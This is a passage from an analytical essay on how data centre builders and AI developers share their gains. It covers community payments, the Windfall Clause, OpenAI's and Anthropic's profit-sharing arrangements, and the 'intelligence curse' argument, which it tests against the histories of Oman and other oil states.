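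The pledges are also hard to check. New power lines have a price, but nobody can observe what electricity would have cost without the data centre. Someone has to estimate how much the data centre raised that cost, and the company has an interest in a low estimate. State regulators can make the pledges more reliable by setting separate electricity rates for very large users, as several of the state measures in the Federation of American Scientists' review would do.

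### Did offers grow with opposition?

If companies pay to secure consent, they should offer more when local people gain more power to stop projects. That power has grown. The Federation of American Scientists tracked 42 local actions on data centres, such as zoning rules and temporary bans. One dated from 2022, two from 2024, six from 2025 and 33 from 2026. The list isn't exhaustive, but the increase is too steep for the researchers' selection of actions to explain it.

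In June 2026, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, supported a permanent ban on data centres. In July, New York's governor ordered the first statewide moratorium on permits, and Prince George's County, Maryland, adopted a two-year pause on the largest data centres (WTOP News' *Prince George's Co. extends pause on hyperscale data center development* (2026)). In August, the city council in Fredericksburg, Virginia, voted 7–0 against rezoning land for two data centre buildings. The city gave up a projected $23.4 million in taxes (Kiser's *No Byte Tonight* (2026)).

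Companies were offering more over the same period. Hoplamazian reports that companies tried harder to win over host communities as public opinion turned against the industry. Lancaster obtained $20 million in late 2025, and Catellus offered more than five times as much the following September. The electricity pledges followed Georgia's 2025 elections, in which anger over data centres and power bills helped Democrats take two seats on the commission that regulates utilities.

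The timing fits the consent explanation, but the projects were also getting larger and the companies richer. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google planned to spend $320 billion on infrastructure in 2025, more than twice what they had spent two years before. If every builder gave away 0.1% of a project's cost and a typical project grew from $1 billion to $10 billion, the typical gift would rise from $1 million to $10 million even without protests. Ruling this out would require yearly figures for gifts as a share of project cost, which are hard to compile because of secrecy.

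Politicians were also asking for more. Maryland's energy office told counties to draw up "wish lists" for data centre companies. The consent explanation partly accounts for this, since a company would have little reason to give a county what it asked for if the county couldn't refuse it permission to build. But officials may get what they ask for, such as a fire engine, even if no resident has complained.

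Comparing offers within one project avoids the problem of size. In Osage County, Google first offered the county government a few hundred thousand dollars a year in place of taxes. When the commissioners objected, Google left the county out of the tax agreement and dealt with the city of Sand Springs, which had annexed the site. By August 2026 the project faced three lawsuits. A contractor for Google then asked commissioner Steve Talburt what would ease the conflict, and offered extra money for schools or infrastructure. Talburt refused. Opposition is the likeliest reason for the new offer, because Google hadn't become much richer in the meantime. But Google had first responded to opposition by bypassing the commissioners who objected.

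Saline fits the pattern less well. The surrounding township voted to block the campus in 2025, the builder sued, and the township settled in return for a few million dollars for emergency services, farmland and other local needs. The $10 million for the recreation centre came later, on the Friday before the groundbreaking, when the project was already clearly going ahead. It went to the neighbouring city, whose mayor, Brian Marl, had shown the companies around the building during a lunch visit. The companies may have wanted a quiet construction period or a good reputation for the next site. Marl saw the payment as an attempt to win the community's goodwill, but he didn't think it had changed many minds.

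Ellendale's mayor, by contrast, did not formally negotiate. He welcomed the project and has since said this may have been naive. If the consent explanation is right, a town that welcomes a data centre will receive less than one that threatens to refuse it, even if the noise and traffic are the same.

### When money doesn't buy consent

On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). They passed 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and defeated 13 that would have helped data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

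Nine of the 40 results were on advisory questions with no legal force. The places that voted were also atypical, because a question usually reaches the ballot where people are already arguing about a project. But opposition extended beyond these towns. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

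These votes came after the offers, so they can't have caused them, but they do suggest that the offers weren't working. The earlier spending model assumed that money reduces opposition. If a school or a fire engine can't win residents over, growing opposition could lead a company to spend less on residents and more on other ways of getting its project built.

Companies are already trying some of these approaches. The builder at Saline went to court. Ruddock describes a network of political groups, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that spent millions on the 2026 elections and achieved little. Like a mine's payments for guards, such spending can protect a data centre without giving anything to the people who live beside it.

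### Leverage before and after construction

A builder that hasn't started work can look for another site, so the most it will pay a town is roughly how much more the town's site is worth to it than the next best one. If cheap power makes the town's site worth $60 million more than the alternative in the next county, the builder will leave rather than pay $61 million. If that county then bans data centres, and the best remaining site is worth $200 million less than the town's, the town can ask for up to $200 million.

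Moratoria therefore strengthen the bargaining position of towns that stay open to offers. Prince George's County and Frederick County both had pauses in force by September 2026, when Baltimore County extended its own by a year (Bansil 2026, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*). A builder determined to stay in that part of Maryland had fewer places to go. But the United States has more than 3,000 counties, so a few dozen local bans leave plenty of alternatives. Statewide pauses, which the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine want, would rule out many more places.

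A data centre campus, like a mine, can't be moved once it is built, but its neighbours have less leverage over the company than a mine's neighbours do. A crowd can stop ore from leaving by rail, but a data centre sends out its product by cable, so a blocked road might do little harm for weeks. The company may also be able to shift work to another site, and it has few local employees who could go on strike.

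Companies also use contracts to protect themselves from local governments. In DeKalb, local laws passed after the project's approval don't apply to it unless the company accepts them. The protection Catellus wanted in Maryland would have had a similar effect. Zambia's copper companies obtained the same kind of assurance about taxes, but the government later overrode it.

States hold most of the remaining leverage. Data centres replace their computers every few years, so a state that ends its sales-tax exemption can collect tax on the next set. Maryland's governor announced in September that he would seek to repeal the state's exemption (Ramirez, 2026, *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development*). Utility regulators can change what a campus pays for power long after it opens, and in November Democrats won control of Georgia's utility commission.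 A town may get another chance to bargain if the company wants to expand, but otherwise it must rely on what it secured at the start. Voters in Perry, Ohio, seem to have had this in mind in November, when they required companies seeking certain tax breaks for very large data centres to give the community financial guarantees.

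## AI developers' promises to share their profits

People who live far from data centres can't bargain with the owners by refusing a permit. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to make developers promise a share of their profits before the profits exist, while the promise costs little.

### How the Windfall Clause would work

The most detailed proposal is *The Windfall Clause*, which Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues at Oxford expanded into a full report in 2020. Under it, an AI developer would sign a contract promising part of any extremely large profits to a separate body, the distributor.

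The amount owed depends on the developer's yearly profit before tax as a share of world output. The report suggests four bands, purely as an illustration, which work like income tax bands. The dollar figures below assume world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly today's level.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Share owed on profit within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120bn | 0% |
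| 0.1% to 1% | $120bn to $1.2tn | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2tn to $12tn | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12tn | 50% |

Suppose a developer makes $3 trillion in profit in a year, or 2.5% of world output. It would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $360 billion on the remaining $1.8 trillion. The total of $370.8 billion is about 12% of its profit, or roughly $45 for every person alive.

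A developer whose profits were below 1% of world output would owe very little under the clause. On a profit of $1.2 trillion, it would owe 0.9%, slightly less than the 1% of profits that BHP has promised to spend on communities. O'Keefe and colleagues use the word "windfall" only for profits above 1% of world output, and they found no company in history that had made that much. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output.

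The bands also rise with world output. If AI doubled world output to $240 trillion, the developer with $3 trillion in profit would owe $141.6 billion instead of $370.8 billion. This is meant to catch companies that are unusually rich for their time, but it also means that a developer whose technology raises world output owes less on the same profit.

The report leaves open who would receive the money. It says the distributor should spend effectively, have public legitimacy, be acceptable to the companies and answer to outsiders. For example, voters might elect some of the people in charge, or individuals might have the right to challenge their decisions in court. The report acknowledges that these four aims may conflict. It also doesn't settle whether to divide the money by country or by person, which would greatly change how much India and Luxembourg receive.

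### Why a developer might sign before it is rich

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing a promise to share profits could help a developer recruit researchers, who are scarce and often care how companies use their work. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. So a developer that needs few people at its data centres might still share its profits to please its researchers. But these researchers are well-paid specialists, and their influence would last only as long as the developer needed them.

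Signing might also make governments less inclined to seize or heavily tax the company. The report's best historical example is Union Minière, a Belgian mining company that made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

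An early promise is attractive mainly because its expected cost is low. *The Windfall Clause* considers a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Using a discount rate of 10% a year, it estimates the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest American corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The calculation multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method, which divides by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.

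The expected cost of signing the clause rises steeply as a windfall gets closer. If a developer had a 10% chance of owing $370.8 billion a year, starting ten years from now, the expected cost would be about $157 billion. Its directors might then struggle to justify signing. The report's argument that the clause is lawful in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, depends on the expected cost being small when they sign. The report compares the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time and later brought him over $5 billion.

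No developer has publicly signed a Windfall Clause. The leading developers are now much closer to very large profits than they were in 2020, so the cheapest time to sign has probably passed.

### Lower investment and hidden profits

Investors might prefer a developer that hasn't signed. Suppose a project earns 20% a year before tax and the government takes a quarter of that, leaving investors with 15%. A developer in the 20% band would also owe the distributor a fifth of the pre-tax profit, so investors would keep 11%. In the 50% band they would keep 5%, and many could earn more elsewhere.

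O'Keefe and colleagues reply that such profits are too unlikely to affect decisions made today. They add that once a company earns a windfall, sharing the gains matters more than increasing them. They worry more that the clause would help a less public-spirited rival win. They tentatively suggest that the developer pay in shares and let newer investors claim windfall profits before the distributor does. This would protect new investors by reducing what the public receives. They concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid bad incentives.

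A developer might also try to keep its profits from counting under the contract. It could book them in a subsidiary, but the contract can cover the profits of the whole group. It could pay them to shareholders first, but American law requires a company to allow for its debts before it pays dividends. Or it could sell its technology to a company that hasn't signed the contract. According to the report, the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the technology was worth to the seller.

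That answer works only if everyone knows what the technology is worth. Suppose the developer sells it early for $1 trillion, while buyers still doubt that it will work. The developer would owe $8.8 billion, and the distributor would get nothing more even if the technology went on to earn its new owner $3 trillion a year.

### The promise in an English court

An English court might do little about such a sale, according to *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay by a law student who shelved the project in 2023. English courts usually award damages, which aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. But the courts exclude losses that seemed too unlikely when the parties signed, and give no value to a chance that is only "remote speculation".

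This undermines the case for signing early. A developer can afford to make the promise because a windfall looks unlikely, and it can later cite the same low odds to argue that the distributor has lost nothing of value.

A court can also order a developer to keep its promise, unless the promise was purely a gift or keeping it would force the developer to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. A sale to an outsider could therefore prevent such an order.

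A developer may well save money by breaking its promise. If it owed $370.8 billion and saw a 40% chance that a court would make it pay in full, defaulting would cost it about $148 billion on average, plus legal fees. It would therefore expect to save more than $200 billion.

The essay suggests several fixes. Experts, rather than a judge, could value the distributor's loss, or the contract could state that a windfall is a realistic prospect. The distributor could give something in return, so that the promise isn't a gift. The developer could promise shares that nobody can buy elsewhere, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand those over. But a developer would want sceptics on the panel of experts, and a judge might strike out a term that exposed the developer to huge damages for the distributor's loss of something so uncertain.

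Competition law adds a smaller risk. A companion essay, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, warns that if several developers signed and urged others to join, British regulators might treat this as coordination between competitors, and the contracts could be void. It describes this as unlikely but advises developers not to publicise that they have signed. A developer that followed this advice would forgo much of the goodwill that made signing attractive.

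A company that earned several per cent of world output would be one of the most powerful organisations on earth, so even a perfect contract might fail to bind it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributor a stake in the company and access to any AI that could help the company in court. They accept that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

### Would it slow the race or speed it up?

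Larks (2023), a pseudonymous critic, fears in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the clause would give chief executives control of an enormous charitable budget. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company that makes $1 trillion in profit. Without the clause, the chief executive's share of the profit is $100 billion. If the company has to give away half its profit, that share falls to $50 billion, but the chief executive may also decide where the donated $500 billion goes. Someone with strong political views might prefer that, and rivals with opposing views would be even more desperate not to lose the AI race. Companies might then cut corners on safety to win.

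A reader replied that the funds sketched in the original report were all outside the developer's control. Larks answered that management would probably have a lot of influence over the design of any real fund. Among other remedies, Larks suggests naming the recipients in advance, for example by giving everyone in the world an equal cash payment. If every company named the same recipients, the winner would gain no extra power over the money.

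Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) are more optimistic in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. In their model, several firms race to build extremely powerful AI. A firm can go faster by taking fewer precautions, but if the winner has been careless, a disaster may wipe out everyone's gains. Losing to a rival is also bad, but less so than a disaster. The more a firm minds losing, the more safety it will give up to win.

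Suppose two firms know each other's abilities. The leader has an advantage of 0.2, where 1 is the speed a firm gives up by taking every precaution. Each firm regards losing as half as bad as a disaster. The leader's chance of avoiding disaster is its advantage divided by how bad losing is relative to a disaster, or 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 40%.

Now suppose that both firms promise to give away half of the prize, to causes they value 70% as much as keeping the money. Losing matters less, because half of the prize goes to those causes whoever wins. If *t* is the share given away and *d* is how far the donation falls short of keeping the money (here 0.3), the clause multiplies the badness of losing by

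(1 − t) ÷ (1 − td) = 0.5 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.59

The badness of losing falls from 0.5 to about 0.29, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 68%. If the full prize is worth 1, the leader's expected gain rises from 0.40 to 0.58, even though it gives away half the prize, and the loser's expected gain rises from 0.20 to 0.41.

Bova and colleagues found that firms usually had more to gain from joining the clause when the race was more dangerous, for instance because it had more competitors. In their main example, two firms that don't yet know which of them will lead are better off with a clause that gives away the entire prize than with no clause, provided they value the donations about 60% as much as winning.

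The model assumes that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so one refusal can stop it. It also assumes that the winner pays, which is doubtful according to the English analysis. A leader far enough ahead to take every precaution anyway gains nothing by joining. Firms in this model are therefore most likely to agree while none of them dominates.

Firms in the model are more willing to join if they like the causes that receive the money. This is a reason to let them choose the recipients, but Larks's argument is a reason not to.

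### OpenAI's cap and its foundation

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2019. It had begun as a nonprofit and needed outside capital, so it set up a company that capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's nonprofit gave away very little in the meantime. According to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when its operations moved into the company. It gave $7.6 million in grants in 2024.

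In October 2025 OpenAI restructured and removed the cap on its investors' returns. They now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and the power to appoint the company's board.

A fixed stake is worth more to the nonprofit than a cap if the company does fairly well, but much less if it does extremely well. Suppose, for illustration, that the old limits totaled $1 trillion. If the company eventually earned its owners $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, while a 26% stake would bring it $130 billion. If the company earned $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the cap, compared with $1.3 trillion from the stake plus the value of its right to extra shares. The restructuring therefore weakened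 the promise in the case that matters most here, where one developer makes a vast profit.

The OpenAI Foundation is already very rich on paper. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in shares and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion. The New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), reported the same total.

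The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 2.5 cents for every $100 it held. Of this, $40.5 million went to 208 American community organisations, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) described as OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment until then. Many American foundations pay out about 5% of their assets each year. At that rate, the Foundation would have given more than $8 billion. But it had held its new stake for only two months, and it can't spend shares until it sells them.

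Its plans are much larger. At the restructuring it committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience" (protection against harm from AI). In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion for those causes and others, including the effects of AI on jobs and on children's mental health (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it expected to invest this sum over the next year and that part of it would count towards the $25 billion. The $1 billion is about 0.6% of what the Foundation held at the end of 2025.

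The OpenAI Foundation's most easily traced grants come from its People-First AI Fund. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* announced another $9.5 million to complete the first round. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named 163 more American nonprofits that would share $50 million, which brought the fund's total awards to $100 million by October 2026. An AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina Finance, 理财随手记's *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (2026), reports that the Foundation approved a total of $1 billion in the first eight months of 2026 and had already paid several hundred million dollars of it. The article is weak evidence for such a large increase.

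All the fund's recipients are in the United States. Medical research could help people everywhere, but a farmer in Mozambique has no more claim on the Foundation's money than he had on the nonprofit's.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. The pledge covers only what they own. If they held 10% of Anthropic between them, they would give away 8% of the company's value, and other shareholders could keep all of their shares.

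Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have the job of keeping the company to its public mission. They elect a majority of the board and aren't allowed to directly hold Anthropic stock. Despite the trust's name, they don't receive the company's profits or choose charities.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and Fortune described its voting arrangement that month. One share, held through the founders' holding company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the trust elects. The founders can give away the shares they have pledged without losing this vote. They lose it only if the holding company has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it.

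Anthropic's founders can therefore give away much of their wealth without losing much of their power. This may make the pledge easier to keep, since none of them has to choose between donating and keeping control of the company. Sharing the company's own profits would be a separate decision for its board, and neither the pledge nor the trust requires it.

### Who can hold them to it

The promises differ most in what would happen if somebody wanted to break them.

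| Promise | Who could enforce it | Who can change it | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, if a developer signed | The distributor, in court | The developer and distributor together | The distributor, under agreed rules |
| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit and state attorneys general | OpenAI, which removed it with the attorneys general's acceptance | The nonprofit's board |
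| The OpenAI Foundation's shares | The Foundation, as their owner, and attorneys general | The Foundation's board, within charity law | The Foundation's board |
| The Foundation's $25 billion commitment | Probably nobody, beyond the attorneys general's general oversight | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | Probably nobody, until they transfer the shares | Each founder | Each founder |
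| Anthropic's trust | The trustees, by electing directors | Anthropic, under its amendment rules | Nobody, since it shares no profits |

The OpenAI Foundation's shares are the most secure item in the table because the Foundation already owns them. OpenAI could remove the cap before it had ever paid out, but it can't take back the shares. As with Alaska's oil fund, the spending is less secure than the capital, because the Foundation's board can decide to hold its shares for decades.

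That board isn't very independent of the company either. When OpenAI restructured, nearly all of the board's members were also directors of the company. A director on both boards has to weigh the benefit of a grant to a hospital against the risk that selling shares to fund it will lower the company's share price.

No one outside these companies chooses any of the recipients. The Windfall Clause is the only promise in the table that might have given outsiders a say, and nobody has signed it.

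### Taxes, public funds and international sharing

A government can tax a developer without its agreement. The American federal tax on company profits is 21%, which would come to $630 billion on profits of $3 trillion if the developer paid it in full. The Windfall Clause would require $370.8 billion, so a developer that honoured the clause but avoided its taxes could look generous while contributing less than one that just paid its taxes.

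O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes are more democratically legitimate and that companies may comply with them better. They argue for a private promise because it needs only a few companies to agree and could send money abroad, whereas an American tax would mainly benefit Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. They would let a well-designed global tax replace the promise, but not a poorly designed national one.

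Taxes could also make a developer's promise hard to keep. Larks points out that the clause applies to profit before tax, but American companies can usually deduct donations only up to 10% of their income. If a government taxed the top slice of a developer's profit at 55%, with no deduction for the 50% owed under the clause, the developer would owe 105% of that slice. Applying the clause to profit after tax would solve this.

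A government could set up a public fund to hold shares in AI companies instead of waiting for them to make taxable profits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed such a fund for the United States in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would pay 2.5% of their value each year in shares, and the fund would make payments to every adult citizen. The Foundation's stake implies that OpenAI was worth about $540 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI would owe the fund about $13.5 billion a year at that value, which is over half of the Foundation's total commitment of $25 billion.

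None of this helps people in countries that have no large AI company to tax. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to reach them. Rich countries or companies could share the resources for building AI, such as computing power; widen access to finished AI systems; or share the money AI earns. A country with little electricity may gain more from money than from free access to a chatbot, while a country with good engineers may prefer computing power so it can build its own systems.

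The paper's reasons for sharing AI benefits include economic development, greater technological independence for poorer countries, and the geopolitical interests of the countries that share. A government might offer benefits to win allies or to persuade other countries to accept common safety rules. This is the consent explanation applied to states. Countries could bargain for a share if the leading AI powers needed their cooperation, but would otherwise depend on those powers' goodwill.

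How much AI would have to earn to support everybody is a separate problem. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income in an AI-Automated Economy*, Aran Nayebi (2025) models a payment to all Americans costing 11% of national income, or very roughly $1,000 a month for each adult. The model assumes that no new kinds of job appear and that the government captures about 15% of the profits from AI. Under those assumptions, AI would need to be around six times as productive as existing automation to fund the payment. If the government captured a third of the profits, about three times would be enough.

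The threshold depends heavily on competition. A monopolist charges high prices and earns large rents, which the government can tax. If many developers compete, prices fall, the rents shrink, and AI has to become far more productive before the same tax can fund the payment. People would gain from the lower prices, but someone who had lost their job to AI and had no other income could still buy very little.

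## Where the comparison between extraction and AI holds and where it fails

Promises to share AI profits would matter most if people lost their other sources of income. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argue that AI is leading to this by default. Their essays build on Laine's earlier *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at most paid work. Laine argued that once money can buy that work from machines, states and companies lose their incentive to care about people.

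### The intelligence curse, premise by premise

The argument has five steps:

1. Powerful actors, such as states and large companies, invest in people for two reasons. People bring them money through taxes or profits, and people can threaten their power by voting or rebelling.
2. AI will do almost all work better and more cheaply than people, so educating or employing someone will no longer bring in money.
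3. The money will come from AI instead. Companies will earn it by selling AI, and states will earn it by taxing those companies.
4. People without an income will struggle to make demands, and a government with AI surveillance and cheap drones could detect and crush a revolt.
5. Competition will punish generosity. A company that keeps its human staff will lose to one that replaces them, and a state that taxes AI heavily to support its citizens may fall behind other states.

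Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but nobody with money would gain anything by paying for the school.

The two reasons in the first step resemble the labour and consent explanations for community investment. The mining record supports the labour reason fairly well, since the Copperbelt's new owners provided less once workers were easy to replace. It is harder to say whether people who are no longer needed as workers can still make powerful actors pay.

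Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia got about 75% of its revenue from oil. If rich countries' reliance on company taxes rises towards Saudi Arabia's reliance on oil, the resource curse is taking hold. Governments are still far from that point. Taxes on employment made up about 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue, according to Chris Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*.

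States need people to pay taxes, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, points out that they also need people to staff their security forces and legal systems. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, and AI could remove that worry.

### Objections and replies

Many technologists reject the second step. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an optimistic camp that expects AI to take over parts of jobs while entrepreneurs create new industries that employ people as well as use AI. Drago and Laine answer that earlier inventions needed people to operate them. A laptop, for example, made an office analyst more productive but could not do the analyst's job.

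Dorrell reports on modelling by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough. Wages collapse if machines can eventually do everything, and the collapse can come earlier if automation outpaces investment in new equipment and buildings. If the optimists are right, workers keep their bargaining power and the intelligence curse never starts.

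Other critics doubt the evidence on oil states. Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo differ in too many ways for their resources to explain the gap between them, and many resource-rich countries were poor and badly governed before anyone found oil. It is also easier for a government not to provide a service, such as a school, than to take away one that voters already use.

Many studies also make the statistical mistake of comparing oil states with other countries that have the same income per head. Suppose a country earns $5,000 a head from ordinary work and $15,000 from oil. These studies would compare it with a country that reached $20,000 through decades of industry and schooling, so the oil state looks like a failure even if oil improved its schools. A few studies avoid this mistake, and they find that resources help human development.

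Drago and Laine reply with research on how a state's source of income shapes its institutions. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states with fairly strong democracies did not. This exception weakens their case considerably, because the leading American developers have their headquarters and most of their customers in democracies. They answer that AI would weaken democracy too, by removing governments' economic reasons to want educated and free citizens.

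People may also stop the process before they lose their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Dorrell cites American dockworkers, who demanded a ban on automated cranes and gates and won protection against fully automated equipment, and Hollywood screenwriters, who won limits on AI after a strike of nearly five months. Both groups succeeded while employers still needed them, much as a mine's neighbours can win the most before construction.

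Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist incentives for a long time, but they think incentives usually win in the end. They point out that almost all farming societies became rigid hierarchies, whatever their people might have preferred. One critic feared an AI-assisted coup more than slow economic change. Drago and Laine replied that a coup becomes easier once the economy no longer needs most people.

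### Why Oman built schools

Oil states offer the best test of whether people who are not economically needed can still obtain benefits. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) begins with Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents.

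*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so, wrongly lists Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the oil money.

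Finding oil was not enough to bring schools to Oman. Sultan Said, who ruled when companies found it in the 1960s, thought schooling bred rebellion. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." In 1968 he spent 75% of his budget on defence, 1.3% on health and 0.8% on education.

A rebellion began in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. By 1968 its leaders were Marxists who wanted to overthrow the whole regime, and a second movement soon began organising in the rest of the country. In July 1970 Qaboos deposed his father, the sultan, with British help. Qaboos and the British believed that development would prevent a revolution.

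The number of schoolchildren in Oman rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year. The country had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Oil income was growing so fast that Qaboos could fund both schools and soldiers. In 1975 he spent 45% of a budget of more than 500 million rials on defence and security. That left at least 275 million for everything else, about six times the entire budget of 1971.

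Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern worldwide. They compared each country where a mass movement seriously threatened the regime with a weighted mix of unthreatened countries that had followed a similar path until then. In oil-rich states facing a movement seeking to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than expected over the next 15 years. They found no such gain in oil-poor states, which had less money to spend, or in oil-rich states facing separatists.

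A ruler can win over rebels who want a share of the oil money, but schools won't satisfy separatists who want their own country. Residents who want no data centre at all are more like the separatists, which may be why gifts such as a new fire engine change so few minds.

These results come from few countries, and the enrolment figure from only nine. The effect was clear only for left-wing movements, which tend to demand redistribution. Eibl and Hertog also found no clear effect when they replaced oil income with mineral income, although mineral rents are much smaller, so an effect would be harder to detect. British advisers had unusual influence in Oman. Rebellions don't happen at random, so something else about the threatened countries could explain part of the gain.

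Even so, the study supports the intelligence curse's claim that rulers with independent wealth won't fund welfare just because they can afford it. But it also found evidence against the intelligence curse, since people whose taxes the ruler didn't need could still get schools and clinics by threatening his power.

Drago and Laine aren't reassured by Oman. They argue that its ruler still has an incentive to neglect people, that he could return to repression at any time, and that AI will make revolts much easier to detect and defeat. Oman's history is evidence against the point about repression, since its left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s and the government has continued to provide generous services ever since. The point about revolts is stronger, because Sultan Qaboos feared a revolt that he might lose, and no oil state has yet had machines that could protect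 its ruler without soldiers.

A token payment may not prevent conflict. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but a small share can trigger it. They found that direct payments to people prevented violence more effectively than transfers to local governments, although the transfers led to higher consumption.

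### How a state differs from a firm

*The Intelligence Curse* treats states and companies as the same kind of actor, but they face very different threats. A ruler who loses to rebels loses the oil, his position and perhaps his life, so he might sensibly give up half his income to stay in power. A company facing a blockade loses some weeks of output at one site, so it will pay no more than that output is worth. It can also close the site and operate elsewhere, which a ruler can't do.

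States also have duties that companies never took on, such as funding schools for millions of children. A company that stops making grants usually does much less harm than a government that stops funding schools, because the company's community investment was small to begin with.

The closest thing to a revolution that a company faces is a government seizing it, breaking it up or withdrawing its permission to operate. People who live far from a developer's sites can therefore get a share if their government can make the developer pay and they can make their government pass the money on. In Equatorial Guinea, the government could make offshore oil companies pay because they needed its consent, but the public could not make it pass the money on. In Oman, both conditions were met. Most countries have no large AI developer under their jurisdiction, so for them making the developer pay is the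 difficult part.

### What changes when the product is AI

People who live near a copper mine rarely buy its copper, but almost anyone can use a chatbot, so if AI developers compete, they may pass much of their gain on to users through low prices. Suppose a billion families would each pay up to $50 a month for an AI tutor, and competition cuts the price to $5. Together, the families would gain $540 billion a year, more than the Windfall Clause would collect from a developer with $3 trillion in profit. Keyun Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, notes that a plentiful digital product can be extremely useful and still sell for almost nothing, while a monopolised input can stay expensive.

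Because AI is sold to the public, it is more likely than copper to benefit people widely, but this advantage is smallest when one developer dominates, since a monopolist could charge the same families $45. Low prices also do little for someone who has lost their income and needs to pay rent. Drago and Laine suggest that companies could end up trading mostly with one another, in which case a developer would hardly need ordinary customers.

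By contrast, mobility weakens the bargaining position of both the town that hosts a campus and governments that want to tax the profits. Unlike a mining firm, which can't move a copper deposit, a developer can often run the same work on computers in another state or country. Dorrell cites International Monetary Fund researchers who modelled a 15% tax on capital income in Britain. In their model, the tax reduced inequality, but households lost more than twice as much income in total as it raised. Mobility has limits, though, because a large campus needs a power supply that few places can offer quickly.

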